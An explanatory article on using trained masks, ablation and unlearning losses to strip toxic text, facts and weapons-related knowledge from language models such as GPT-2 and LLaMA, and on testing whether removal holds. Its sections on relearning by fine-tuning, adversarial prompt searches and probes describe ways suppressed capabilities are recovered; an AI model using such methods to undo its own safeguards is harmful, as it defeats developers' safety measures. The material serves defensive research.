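# Trained masks and gradient methods for removing unwanted behaviour from neural networks, and how well the removal holds

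## What it means to switch off part of a model

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, often billions, which a training procedure has adjusted to fit examples. Sometimes the trained network does things its developers do not want, such as writing insults, reciting private details, or answering questions about weapons. They could retrain it from scratch without the offending examples, but for a large model that is usually too expensive. They can instead alter the existing network, for example by finding the parts that produce the unwanted behaviour and switching them off. It is generally harder to determine whether the behaviour is then gone or has only stopped appearing in ordinary use.

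The adjustable numbers in a neural network are called weights. Each weight sets how strongly one value inside the network influences another. A neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a simple fixed function to it, and outputs one number, called its activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, which the network computes in order to produce its answer.

Today's language models are transformers, which have attention heads as well as neurons. A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every possible next token. Within each layer of a transformer, a block of neurons works on each token position separately, while attention heads carry information from earlier positions to later ones. Given "Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", attention heads carry the name John to the end of the sentence. Heads and neuron blocks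 both add their output to the residual stream, a running sum that every layer takes as input. What a head adds in the third layer is therefore still part of the twentieth layer's input, and changing one component alters the input to everything after it.

Training needs a measure of error, called the loss. For a language model, this is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a body of text. The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as each weight changes. If the gradient for some weight is 3, raising that weight by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.03. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then recomputes the gradient and repeats. Fine-tuning continues this training on a smaller, specially chosen dataset.

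### Masks and ablation

A component is any part of a network that an experimenter can switch off separately, such as a weight, a neuron, an attention head, or a connection between two of these. A mask is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one per component. Each number multiplies its component's value, so 1 leaves the component unchanged and 0 switches it off. Switching a component off is called ablation, and permanently ablating weights or neurons is called pruning.

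*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out that a transformer has no null value for a component's output. Later layers will still read some value there, so the experimenter has to choose one. Zero ablation uses zero, and mean ablation uses the component's average output over a reference set, usually of ordinary inputs.

Suppose a neuron represents the feature "this text is insulting", where a feature is a property of the input or planned output that the network represents internally. The neuron's activation is 5 on ordinary text and 9 on insulting text. A later neuron doubles that activation and subtracts 10. The higher the result, the more likely the next word is to be insulting.

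| | Intact | Zero ablation | Mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First neuron, ordinary text | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| First neuron, insulting text | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Later neuron, ordinary text | 0 | −10 | 0 |
| Later neuron, insulting text | 8 | −10 | 0 |

Both kinds of ablation erase the difference between insulting and ordinary text. Mean ablation does only that, so the later neuron behaves as it always did on ordinary text. Zero ablation also removes the constant 5 that the later neuron had adjusted to during training, so that neuron outputs −10, a value that later parts of the network have never received. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) describes mean ablation as deleting the information that varies across the reference inputs and preserving whatever is constant. The result also depends on the reference inputs. If half of them had been insulting, the mean would have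 been 7, and the later neuron would have output 4 on every text.

With a mask value m, an activation a and a replacement value r, the general rule is

value used = m × a + (1 − m) × r

where r is 0 for zero ablation and the average for mean ablation.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two ways in which an ablation can do damage. Deletion is the loss of the information that the component carried about the input. Spoofing occurs when the replacement value misinforms the later layers, either by making one input look like another or by producing a combination that never arose in training. To estimate the share of each, they searched for the constant that did the least damage and compared it with the usual choices, using the John-and-Mary task in GPT-2-small, an early language model from OpenAI. For the median component, the best constant did 11.1% as much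 damage as zero and 33.0% as much as the mean. Roughly nine-tenths of the damage from zero ablation therefore came from using zero as the replacement, not from losing the component's information. When someone tries to remove a behaviour, damage to the model's other abilities, or even the disappearance of the behaviour itself, may owe more to the replacement value than to the loss of the component.

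In experiments on image classifiers, however, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found zero ablation significantly less damaging than mean ablation. A plausible reason is that neurons in such networks often output exactly zero on most inputs. A neuron that outputs 0 on ninety images and 10 on the other ten has a mean of 1, a value it never takes. The number of components ablated at once also seems to matter. In *Through the Looking Glass*, ablating only the components necessary for a prediction gave results within seven percentage points of each other for all the replacements tested. Replacing everything except those components preserved the prediction in 33% of cases with zeros and in 3% with values taken from other inputs.

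### Three uses of gradients

Researchers still have to choose which components to switch off. They can't try every combination, because GPT-2-small's 144 attention heads alone allow more than 10^43 on-off masks. Gradients make the problem manageable, and researchers use them in three ways.

The most direct method is to train the mask. Gradient descent adjusts the mask values while the weights stay fixed, and the loss is lower for masks that stop the behaviour and preserve other performance.

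Gradients can also be used to score components. The experimenter computes how sensitive the loss is to each component on examples of the unwanted behaviour, and often on ordinary examples too, then deletes the components that matter much for the unwanted behaviour and little for ordinary examples. This takes little compute, since one pass through the network yields a score for every weight. But a gradient describes the effect of a very small change, so it may not predict the effect of deleting a component entirely. Li and Janson make this objection to gradient-based importance in general, arguing that it is local and can misjudge how much a component matters overall in a strongly nonlinear network.

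Masks can also control which weights learn from which data. In gradient routing, developers mask the gradients during training so that chosen data change only chosen components. Developers can later delete those components. In a milder version, they correct a finished model by updating only selected weights.

### Unlearning by further training

Much of the work on removing knowledge trains the model further, with a loss that penalises the unwanted material, instead of switching parts off. This work supplies the standard methods for comparison and most of the evidence on whether removal lasts. Unlearning in this sense means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned a particular body of data, the forget set, while keeping its performance on other data, the retain set. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) defines the ideal result as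 a model that behaves like one trained on the retain set alone.

Gradient ascent is the simplest method. It runs training backwards on the forget set, pushing the loss up where training had pushed it down. Write p for the probability that the model gives to an old answer from the forget set. Gradient ascent then minimises

average of log p

and this quantity has no floor. Each time p falls to a hundredth of its former value the loss improves by another 4.6, however small p already is, so the push on the weights never dies away. Zhang and colleagues tested the method on TOFU, a set of biographies of 200 invented authors, with 5% of the authors as the forget set. Forgetting improved for a short while and then got worse again, the model's general usefulness dropped quickly to zero, and it began to produce gibberish. They named this catastrophic collapse.

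NPO, short for negative preference optimization, is their remedy. It treats each old answer as a bad example and penalises the model according to how probable that answer still is compared with p₀, its probability before unlearning began:

(2/β) × average of log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

where β is a positive setting. Take β = 1. Cutting p to a hundredth of p₀ brings the loss from 1.39 down to 0.02, and a further hundredfold cut can gain less than 0.02 more. The push therefore fades once an answer has become improbable, and the collapse comes far more slowly. As β approaches zero, NPO turns back into gradient ascent.

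RMU, or representation misdirection for unlearning, which Li, Pan and colleagues introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), acts on activity inside the model and leaves the answers out of the loss altogether. Let h be the list of activations at one chosen layer for a given token, h₀ the same list in an untouched copy of the model, u a fixed random direction and c a number that sets a length. The loss has two parts:

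on forget-set text: average of ‖h − c·u‖²

on retain-set text: average of ‖h − h₀‖²

Training minimises the first plus a multiple of the second. Text on the forbidden subject then produces large, meaningless activity at that layer, while other text produces nearly the same activity as before. Li and colleagues found that the method works because later layers have trouble processing such large activations. They needed to update only three layers.

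Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues argue in their July 2026 survey, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, that gradient ascent cannot undo training. Each training example changes the effects of earlier ones, so a model's weights are not a sum of separate contributions from which one can be subtracted. Raising the loss on the forget set moves the weights along a new path from their current values, and the loss can become high while most of what encodes the knowledge remains intact.

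### Suppression and removal

Shankar and colleagues distinguish three levels of forgetting. Under behavioural suppression, the model no longer gives the forbidden outputs in response to standard prompts, but its weights may still contain the knowledge. Representation-level attenuation means that the knowledge is also weaker in the model's internal activity, though partial recovery may still be possible. True forgetting means that the model is equivalent, in both behaviour and internals, to one trained from scratch without the data to be forgotten. They match these levels to attackers with increasing access. Suppression holds against somebody who can only send ordinary questions, attenuation makes an attack harder for somebody who also knows the model's design and can retrain it a little, and only true forgetting holds against somebody who has the weights.

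According to the survey, gradient ascent and NPO achieve only suppression, and none of the methods reviewed achieves true forgetting. The survey includes no new tests, so this conclusion rests on other teams' attacks and on reasoning about how the losses work. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) had already reached a similar conclusion in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, which says that methods of this kind typically mask a capability and leave the patterns that enable it largely untouched.

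For most experiments, two coarser terms are enough. Suppression means that the behaviour no longer appears in ordinary use, but what produces it is still in the network. Removal means that what produces it is gone, so that getting the behaviour back takes about as much training as teaching it to a model that never had it. Measuring this retraining is more practical than testing for full equivalence, because retraining a large language model for every comparison is infeasible. Researchers can, however, train smaller models on data that excludes the unwanted material from the start. This is called data filtering, and researchers usually judge removal against the models it produces.

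### WMDP and the meaning of a low score

Many results on removing dangerous knowledge come from a single test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which Li and colleagues released publicly in 2024. At the time, the evaluations that AI companies and governments used for such knowledge were mostly private, so outside researchers had nothing to measure their methods against. WMDP cost more than $200,000 to develop and has 3,668 multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Each question has four answers, so guessing scores 25%.

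Publishing questions about weapons is risky, so the experts who wrote them aimed to test knowledge that precedes, neighbours or forms a component of dangerous knowledge, and removed whatever they judged sensitive. They withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to release and used them as a check. Zephyr-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning. This is some evidence that scores on the public questions track dangerous knowledge.

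RMU, introduced in the same paper, lowered Zephyr-7B's score from 63.7% to 31.2% on the biology questions and from 44.0% to 28.2% on the cybersecurity questions. The model's overall score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. But on MMLU's virology questions, which are close to the target material, its score fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, about the level of guessing. A method that weakens the weights most important to the forget set relative to the retain set did worse on both biology and MMLU, leaving the biology score at 50.2% and lowering the MMLU score by 17 points.

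Li and colleagues reason that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with misuse. This is sensible for a model that nobody has tampered with, but much less safe for one just trained to do badly on this subject. The score depends only on which of the letters A to D the model rates highest after a question in a standard format. A model without the knowledge will guess, but so will a model that has all of it if something between the stored knowledge and the output goes wrong whenever the subject comes up. RMU's loss trains the model towards something very like this failure. Li and colleagues acknowledge that, with only three layers changed, RMU may obfuscate knowledge more than it unlearns it.

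Conversely, a score above chance need not mean that the original material survived. Barez and colleagues stress that a model may reconstruct a dangerous capability from harmless knowledge it was meant to keep.

### Four ways to look further

Standard tests cannot distinguish suppression from removal, so researchers use a relearning test, in which they fine-tune the treated model on a little data and record how fast the behaviour returns. Li and colleagues ran a generous version of this test on Mistral-7B, which they had treated with an early form of their method. They fine-tuned it on the cybersecurity forget set until the loss stopped falling, and its performance on the cybersecurity questions recovered. Some of that recovery may have been new learning, because the fine-tuning text was the material the model was meant to forget. Measuring how much would require the same fine-tuning on a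 model that never had the knowledge. Recovery after training on unrelated text is harder to attribute to new learning, and Barez and colleagues cite several reports of it.

Rephrased questions test whether the forgetting extends beyond the wording used in training. With NPO and gradient ascent it may not, because the probabilities of all possible next tokens must add up to one, so making an old answer less likely makes other answers more likely. Shankar and colleagues describe cases where those other answers are paraphrases of the one that was meant to be removed.

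Adversarial prompting goes further than rewording, because an attacker or a program searches for input that brings out the behaviour. Li and colleagues ran an automated search against Yi-34B, a larger model, using one biology question and one cybersecurity question. The search succeeded against the untreated model in fewer than 50 steps, but the model treated with RMU was still producing gibberish after 2,500. This is weak evidence, since it covers only two questions and one search method, and a different search might succeed.

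Internal measurement examines the model's activations or weights instead of its output. A common tool is the linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict the right answer from the activations. If it succeeds, the information is present whatever the model outputs. Li and colleagues trained probes on half of the biology and cybersecurity questions and tested them on the other half, at every layer, and the probes did only slightly better than chance. They concluded that RMU does more than hide knowledge superficially. But a linear probe can find only information that is active at that moment in a simple form, and RMU disturbs the same activations that the probe reads. The knowledge could remain in the weights while the disturbance blocks their normal effect, which would fit with the recovery of the cybersecurity score under fine-tuning.

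## Learned masks on connections: toxic text in GPT-2

Li, Davies and Nadeau (2023), in *Circuit Breaking*, trained a mask to stop GPT-2-small from writing toxic text, which is offensive or full of swearing. They left the weights unchanged and looked for a small number of connections between components that they could remove to disable the behaviour. The short workshop paper's results are preliminary, but it presents the whole method simply and includes measurements detailed enough to show how well the method worked. Despite its similar name, the later "circuit breakers" method cuts no connections and instead retrains a model so that its internal representations change when it produces harmful text.

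### GPT-2 as a graph of connections

GPT-2-small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one block of neurons. With the input and output, that makes 158 nodes. Because the residual stream is a running sum, a head in the fifth layer takes in the original input plus the outputs of every head and neuron block in the first four layers. Li, Davies and Nadeau treat each term of that sum as a separate connection from the component that produced it to the component that uses it.

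The model therefore has 11,611 connections in total. A head in layer i has 1 + 13(i − 1) incoming connections, one from the input and 13 from each earlier layer. A neuron block has 13i, because it also receives connections from the 12 heads in its own layer. Over all 12 layers, this gives 10,440 connections into heads and 1,014 into neuron blocks. The remaining 157 go into the output.

Cutting a connection is more selective than ablating a component. Suppose head A in the second layer writes something that heads B and C, in later layers, use for different purposes. Ablating A removes its output from the input to both, whereas ablating the connection from A to B replaces A's term only in the sum that B receives as input, and C still receives A's output. This is useful because one component often does several unrelated jobs. However, A can still influence B indirectly through any component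 between them.

An ablated connection needs a replacement value. Li, Davies and Nadeau trained one mask using zeros and another using the source component's mean output over ordinary text, which are the two usual choices.

### The objective

Each connection has a mask value w, which blends the source's output with the replacement value by the general rule for masks. All 11,611 values start at 1, so the model begins unaltered. Gradient descent then changes them to minimise

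loss on ordinary text − α × loss on toxic text + λ × penalty on ablations

The first term preserves normal performance, the second rewards the model for predicting toxic text badly, and the third keeps the number of cuts small. The setting α was 0.2 for the zero-ablation mask and 0.15 for the mean-ablation mask. The setting λ grew during training according to (t − 20)/10,000, where t marks progress through training. Because the penalty starts weak, training can first find a set of cuts that stops the behaviour and later undo those that contribute little.

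The paper misstates the penalty for GPT-2. It gives the sum of the mask values, which as written would penalize connections that stay on and so encourage ablation. The stated aim is to discourage ablation, and a second experiment in the same paper, on images of digits, uses a penalty that does this, the sum of √(1 − w), where w is a mask value. The square root also tends to push mask values towards 0 or 1, because half-ablating two connections gives a penalty of 2 × √0.5, or about 1.41, while fully ablating one and leaving the other alone gives a penalty of 1.

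When training ends, the method cuts every connection whose mask value is at or below a threshold and resets the other mask values to 1. The threshold in the digit experiment was 0.5.

Li, Davies and Nadeau argue that fine-tuning all the weights on the first two terms, instead of training a mask, could lead the model to memorise the collected toxic examples. GPT-2's ordinary training text also contains some toxic passages, so the objective rewards predicting those well while predicting the collected examples badly. A model with over a hundred million adjustable weights can do both by memorisation. A mask with 11,611 values, most of which must stay at 1, has much less capacity to memorise and has to rely on how the network already divides functions among its connections.

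### A worked example with two connections

A network with only two connections shows how the three terms trade off. Let their mask values be m₁ and m₂, and suppose that

harmful score = 3m₁ + m₂

useful loss = 0.5(1 − m₁) + 4(1 − m₂)

The first connection causes most of the harm and contributes little to useful behaviour, while the second causes a little harm but contributes a lot. Training minimises the sum of the harmful score, the useful loss and a penalty of λ for each ablated connection.

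| Connections cut | Harmful score | Useful loss | Total at λ = 1 | Total at λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| First | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Second | 3 | 4 | 8 | 10 |
| Both | 0 | 4.5 | 6.5 | 10.5 |

At λ = 1 the best choice is to cut the first connection and keep the second, which leaves one unit of harm. At λ = 3 it is best to cut nothing. Gradient descent reaches the same answers without listing the combinations. The total changes with m₁ at the rate 3 − 0.5 − λ, or 2.5 − λ. At λ = 1 this rate is positive, so lowering m₁ reduces the total, and m₁ falls to 0. At λ = 3 the rate is negative, so m₁ stays at 1. For m₂ the rate is −3 − λ, which is negative for every penalty, including λ = 0, so the second connection is always kept.

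The remaining unit of harm comes from a connection that does more good than harm, so it is not a failure of the search. No mask on these two connections can remove that harm and keep the benefit, but a mask on smaller parts of the network might.

When λ is exactly 2.5, every value of m₁ gives the same total, so training could leave m₁ at 0.4. A threshold of 0.5 would then round it to 0. This does no harm here because the example is linear, but in a real network, how later layers respond to a 40% signal is a poor guide to how they respond to no signal, so the rounded model may behave differently from the one that training optimised.

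### Gates that can be exactly zero

Researchers had met this problem before, in compressing networks. Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L_0 Regularization*, wanted to minimise

average loss + λ × number of weights that are not zero

by giving each weight a gate that is either on or off. But a count has no useful gradient, because it stays flat and then jumps. The general remedy is to relax the gate. Training treats it as a random quantity that can take intermediate values, adjusts the odds of its being on, and penalises the expected count, which changes smoothly.

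Their version, the hard concrete distribution, makes a gate in four steps. Each gate has one trainable number c.

1. Draw a random number u, evenly distributed between 0 and 1.
2. Compute s = sigmoid((log(u/(1 − u)) + c)/β). The sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and the temperature β, when it is below 1, pushes most results towards the two ends.
3. Stretch the range a little beyond 0 and 1. With the stretch that the paper uses as its illustration, from −0.1 to 1.1, this gives 1.2s − 0.1.
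4. Set anything below 0 to exactly 0 and anything above 1 to exactly 1.

With c = 0 and β = 0.5, a draw of u = 0.1 gives s = 0.012, which stretches to −0.085, so the gate is 0. A draw of u = 0.4 gives s = 0.31 and a gate of 0.27, and a draw of u = 0.9 gives a gate of 1. The gate is exactly 0 in about 23% of draws, exactly 1 equally often, and between 0 and 1 otherwise. Raising c makes a gate of 1 more likely and a gate of 0 less likely. Because the draw u does not depend on c, the training procedure can compute how the loss would change if c changed slightly, and so train c by gradient descent as usual.

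With these settings, the chance that a gate is nonzero is sigmoid(c + 1.2). The penalty uses the sum of these chances over all gates, which is the expected number of nonzero gates. After training, the noise is removed and each gate takes the value 1.2 × sigmoid(c) − 0.1, limited to the range from 0 to 1. A gate is fully off if c is below about −2.4 and fully on if c is above 2.4.

Unlike a plain mask, stretched gates expose the network to exact zeros and ones throughout training, so switching a gate off at the end disrupts the network less. Plain concrete gates, which leave out the stretching, never reach exactly zero. Compression penalises gates that are on, to keep their number small. Removing a behaviour with few cuts would instead mean penalising the chance that a gate is off. *Circuit Breaking* cites Louizos and colleagues but uses plain mask values and a threshold.

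Researchers have also used hard concrete gates to find neurons tied to memorised text. *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025) describes a 2024 comparison by Chang and colleagues in which hard concrete was among the methods that identified these neurons well. Removing the neurons often affected memorisation of other passages too.

### What cutting 12 connections did

Li, Davies and Nadeau used toxic excerpts from posts on 4chan's Politically Incorrect board that Google's Perspective classifier had scored above 0.9 out of 1 for toxicity. For ordinary text, they used 10,000 samples from OpenWebText, a public approximation of GPT-2's training data. The zero-ablation mask cut 12 connections, and the mean-ablation mask cut 84.

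They compared the masks with three ways of changing the weights. Gradient ascent trained the model only to raise its loss on toxic text. Task arithmetic fine-tuned a copy of the model to be more toxic and subtracted the resulting change in weights from the original weights. Joint fine-tuning used the first two terms of the mask's training objective, with α = 0.2, and stopped early to avoid overfitting.

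To measure toxicity, they prompted each model with toxic text and had a second classifier, Detoxify, score its continuations from 0 to 1. They also measured the loss on toxic text, on ordinary text, and on ordinary text that follows a toxic passage. The third loss shows whether a model becomes much worse at predicting ordinary text after a toxic passage.

| | Toxicity, all toxic prompts | Toxicity, worst prompts | Loss, toxic text | Loss, ordinary text | Loss, ordinary text after toxic text |
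|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.453 | 0.944 | 4.954 | 4.264 | 4.617 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.015 | 0.013 | 21.339 | 15.287 | 18.415 |
| Task arithmetic | 0.351 | 0.631 | 5.357 | 4.427 | 4.731 |
| Joint fine-tuning | 0.009 | 0.008 | 11.817 | 4.240 | 7.402 |
| 12 connections cut | 0.328 | 0.567 | 5.027 | 4.280 | 4.623 |
| 84 connections cut | 0.280 | 0.441 | 4.895 | 4.180 | 4.515 |

Cutting 12 connections lowered toxicity by 28% overall and by 40% on the worst prompts, those where the original model's continuations scored above 0.9. It barely worsened performance on ordinary text. Joint fine-tuning nearly eliminated toxicity, but after a toxic passage the loss on ordinary text rose by 2.8, so the model gave the correct next token about a sixteenth of its former probability. The fine-tuned model's very low toxicity score may therefore be partly due to broken text. Gradient ascent ruined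 the model completely.

The masks look less effective when judged by the loss on toxic text. *Circuit Breaking* defines removal as making this loss high while leaving unrelated behaviour alone. The 12 cuts raised it by only 0.07, and the 84 cuts slightly lowered it, so the model became a little better at predicting toxic posts even though it wrote fewer of its own. The paper's text claims that the 12-connection mask beats task arithmetic on every measure, but task arithmetic raised this loss by more. Most words in a toxic post are harmless, so an average over whole posts could hide a large change on a few offensive words. Still, these results are consistent with partial suppression and give no evidence that GPT-2 had lost its knowledge of toxic language.

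The digit experiment came closer to its goal. Li, Davies and Nadeau trained a small network, with one hidden layer of 50 neurons, on handwritten digits and then tried to make it fail on 3s. They merged the ten digits into five pairs, so each output served two digits and the mask could not succeed just by cutting off the output for 3. Using 30 examples, they trained a mask that cut 400 of about 38,000 connections. Accuracy on new 3s fell from nearly perfect to 21%, where guessing gives 20%, while accuracy on other digits fell from 99% to 97%. Each connection in this network is a single weight, so the mask could cut much finer parts than in GPT-2.

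All the GPT-2 tests used text that the mask had not been trained on, which rules out simple memorisation of the examples. Li, Davies and Nadeau did not fine-tune the masked model to see whether toxicity returned. They also did not report testing reworded prompts, searching adversarially for prompts that still produced toxic text, or probing the model's activations. They did not cut 12 random connections for comparison, so it is hard to say how much of the effect came from the choice of connections.

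### Whether a successful cut locates the behaviour

Cutting a connection can stop a behaviour that is computed elsewhere, so this result does not show that GPT-2 computes toxicity in the 12 connections. For example, if one component detects a hostile passage and another selects a matching insult, cutting the only connection between them stops the insults. Li, Davies and Nadeau claim only that their method finds a cut across the circuit for a behaviour, not the circuit itself. The 12 connections are also necessary for at most part of the toxicity, since much of it remained without them.

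The objective also favours cutting connections whose removal does little damage to other behaviour. In the two-connection example, training never cuts the second connection, though it contributes a quarter of the harm, so anyone using the mask to locate the harm would miss it. The 12-connection mask replaced the cut connections' values with zeros, and part of its effect may come from the zeros themselves. The mean-ablation mask needed 84 cuts for a broadly similar effect, which is at least a reason not to treat either set as the definitive location of the behaviour.

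A direct check is to apply the same intervention to another model, as *Model Surgery* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024; conference version 2025) did with LLaMA2-7B, which has some fifty times as many weights as GPT-2-small. Its own method switches neurons on instead of off. The researchers first trained a linear probe to tell toxic from harmless text by the model's activations, with about 90% accuracy. The probe supplies a direction, a pattern of activity that goes with toxic text. They then picked the 16,384 neurons, out of 352,256, whose input weights pointed most nearly opposite to that direction and which therefore tended to stay silent on toxic text. Adding a multiple of the direction to those weights makes the neurons fire on toxic text, which pushes the model's activity away from toxic output.

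The table gives toxicity rates on two public sets of prompts, for the full method and for variants that change one ingredient.

| | RealToxicityPrompts | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 51.4 | 79.1 |
| Full method | 5.17 | 39.9 |
| Random direction, chosen neurons | 41.2 | 76.9 |
| Toxic direction, random neurons | 15.0 | 74.5 |
| Toxic direction subtracted from the neurons most aligned with it | 34.8 | 79.9 |

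General ability fell only slightly, from an average of 35.9 to 34.9 over four tests. On RealToxicityPrompts, editing random neurons achieved almost four-fifths of the full reduction, so someone who had edited only those neurons and used only that test might have concluded that they were the source of toxicity. On ToxiGen, editing the same neurons achieved about an eighth of the reduction, so the choice of neurons mattered a great deal. The last variant is the closest to ablation because it weakens the response of the neurons that look most toxic. It had no effect on ToxiGen, so the neurons most associated with the behaviour were a poor place to intervene against it.

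Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDetox*, tried to choose attention heads by something stronger than association. They wanted heads that are both necessary for toxic output, so that it would not have occurred had the head's activity been different, and sufficient, so that the activity would bring it about. No one can observe both outcomes for the same sentence, so they estimated a lower bound from ordinary runs of the model. For each head, they fitted a linear prediction of toxicity from the head's output and from a summary of the context that all heads share. If b is the head's contribution to the prediction for one sentence and k is the context's contribution, both measured from their averages, the head's score is

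(1/2σ²) × sum over sentences of (b² + 2bk)

where σ² is the variance of the prediction's error. The word "causal" depends on the assumption that the summary captures everything the heads have in common, which Wang, Chen and colleagues acknowledge may fail.

They tested the ranking by ablating the top-ranked of LLaMA-3-8B's 1,024 heads. Removing 36 lowered the toxicity score on ToxiGen by 16.4%, from 0.250 to 0.209. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by 24%, from 13.0 to 16.1, though the paper describes this as near the baseline. Ablating 36 heads chosen by the accuracy of linear probes instead left toxicity at 0.239 and raised perplexity to 30.5, and ablating 12 heads chosen this way increased toxicity. The new score therefore picks better heads, but the drop in toxicity is much smaller than it should be if toxicity resided in those heads.

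Steering the same 36 heads, by adding a correction to their outputs as the model generates text, lowered toxicity to 0.183, or to 0.173 when the correction was adapted to each input. Adapted corrections to random heads reached only 0.245. The corrections to the 36 heads also worked almost as well on two other datasets. These heads are evidently good places to influence toxic output, though most of the computation that produces it could still happen elsewhere.

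Wang, Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned the selected heads to raise their scores, so that toxicity would depend more on those heads. They describe this as permanent unlearning. Toxicity fell to 0.220 without any steering, but the training objective concentrates information about toxicity in the heads and does not erase it. They report no experiment that deletes the heads afterwards, which would be the natural next step, and they did not test whether further fine-tuning brings the toxicity back.

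In *Where Does Toxicity Live?* (May 2026), Beniwal and Singh compared models of one to three billion weights and found signs of toxicity in different places. They ranked layers by how much stronger the gradients were on toxic than on neutral prompts. The highest-scoring layers were early in TinyLlama and late in Llama-3.2-3B. Within each model, attention heads and neuron blocks stood out at similar depths. Editing the neuron blocks reduced toxicity by about six percentage points, while editing attention alone increased it by about four, according to the safety classifier PolyGuard. A second classifier, LlamaGuard, rated the attention edits an improvement, so even the direction of a measured effect can depend on the scorer. The two classifiers also differed by 25 to 40 points on the same unedited outputs. Beniwal and Singh suggest that PolyGuard also penalises refusals and evasive answers.

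Their strongest edits show a worse problem with such scores, which can fall to zero when an edit breaks the model. One edit to ten layers of Llama-3.2-3B cut the toxicity rate measured by PolyGuard from 39.8% to zero, but perplexity rose from 22 to 9,297 and the model wrote nonsense. The same setting also wrecked Gemma-2-2B, but its toxicity rate rose by 21 points. Beniwal and Singh's findings describe toxic knowledge as dispersed across components and different from one architecture to the next. This fits their data better than their conclusion that it is localised rather than distributed.

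## Learned masks on weights: removing a fact and recovering one

The mask that reduced toxic text in GPT-2 could only remove entire connections between components. A mask over individual weights is more precise, and researchers have used one to delete chosen facts from a model. Others have trained the same kind of mask to recover facts that an earlier edit seemed to have replaced. Facts are easier to test than toxicity because each has a known right answer, to which the model assigns a definite probability.

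### Deleting a few facts from GPT-2

Bayazit, Foroutan and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models*, tested whether a model knows that a house is a building by giving it "A house is a" and measuring the probability of "building". They took ten small sets of such facts from WordNet, a dictionary database, and ConceptNet, a collection of common-sense statements. The seven WordNet sets have 11 to 19 facts each and the three ConceptNet sets have 36 to 40. For each set they trained a mask over the weights in the upper half of the model's layers, minimising

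1.5 × (forget target facts) + (keep other facts) + (keep ordinary language) + λ × (share of weights deleted)

The first three terms use the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The first compares the masked model's prediction of the missing word with a uniform distribution, in which every token is equally likely. The second and third compare the masked model's predictions with the original model's, on several thousand other facts and on Wikipedia text. The fourth keeps the deleted set small, and λ rises from 2 to 3 over the second half of training.

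The first term reaches its minimum of zero only when the model gives every word the same probability, whereas the objective in gradient ascent has no minimum. Suppose the vocabulary had four words and the model gave the right word, "building", a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each. The term would then be 2.08. Lowering "building" to 0.01 and raising the others to 0.33 each would make the model avoid the right word, but the term would still be 0.60.

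Training samples random gates, much like the hard concrete gates used in compression, but rounds each one to 0 or 1 before running the network. It then computes gradients as if it had not rounded them.

The table gives the average results for the WordNet sets in GPT-2-small. A perplexity of 162 on the target facts means the model typically gave the right word a probability of about 1 in 162.

| | Weights kept | Perplexity, target facts | Perplexity, other facts | Perplexity, Wikipedia text |
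|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100% | 162.4 | 73.2 | 37.7 |
| Trained mask on weights | 98.6% | +590.9 | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| Random weights deleted | 98.6% | +24.3 | +14.6 | +2.2 |
| Trained mask on neurons | 95.3% | +715.9 | +22.2 | +4.1 |

The trained weight mask is selective, and it did about as well on ConceptNet, where it kept 99.1% of the weights. The neuron mask damaged other facts more than deleting random neurons did, probably because a single neuron helps represent many facts. A mask trained without the term for other facts raised perplexity by about 21,000 on the target facts but also by about 1,700 on the rest, so it had largely disabled the model's answers to this kind of prompt.

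The percentages cover only the weights that the mask could delete. GPT-2-small has about 42 million of these, so a loss of 1.4% is roughly 600,000 weights, for an average of 14 facts. Even before deletion, the typical probability of the right word was only about 1 in 162. Deletion lowered it to about 1 in 753, compared with about 1 in 50,000 for a uniform guess over GPT-2's vocabulary. A model that had never learned the facts would also beat a uniform guess, because grammar alone rules out most words, so these figures can't show how much of the knowledge was left.

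In larger GPT-2 models, average perplexity across three sets of target facts rose by 256 with 345 million weights, 5,780 with 774 million and 536 with 1.5 billion. Perplexity on other facts rose by no more than about 3. Results varied widely between runs. For one set of facts in the 345-million-weight model, one run raised perplexity by 282 and another lowered it by 2.5.

The weight masks seem to suppress facts much less when the wording differs from that used in training. Bayazit and colleagues also tested 20 other phrasings of each relation, and conclude that the masks carry over to them. Perplexity on three sets of target facts rose by 492 to 916. But training had used the phrasing with the lowest perplexity, and perplexity on the others averaged 3,231 before masking. If that average holds for these three sets, the rise was only 15% to 28%, whereas perplexity on the same sets at least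 doubled with the trained phrasing.

In another experiment, the facts behind 363 questions in CommonsenseQA, a five-choice test of common sense, were deleted from GPT-2-small, and the model was then fine-tuned on CommonsenseQA's training questions. When fine-tuning adjusted only the final part that chooses an answer, accuracy on the 363 questions was 22.8%, barely above guessing, compared with 37.2% without the deletion. When it adjusted all the weights, accuracy was 39.2%, compared with 42.8% without the deletion. As in other relearning tests, fine-tuning may have taught the model some of the facts again.

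### Different runs, different subnetworks

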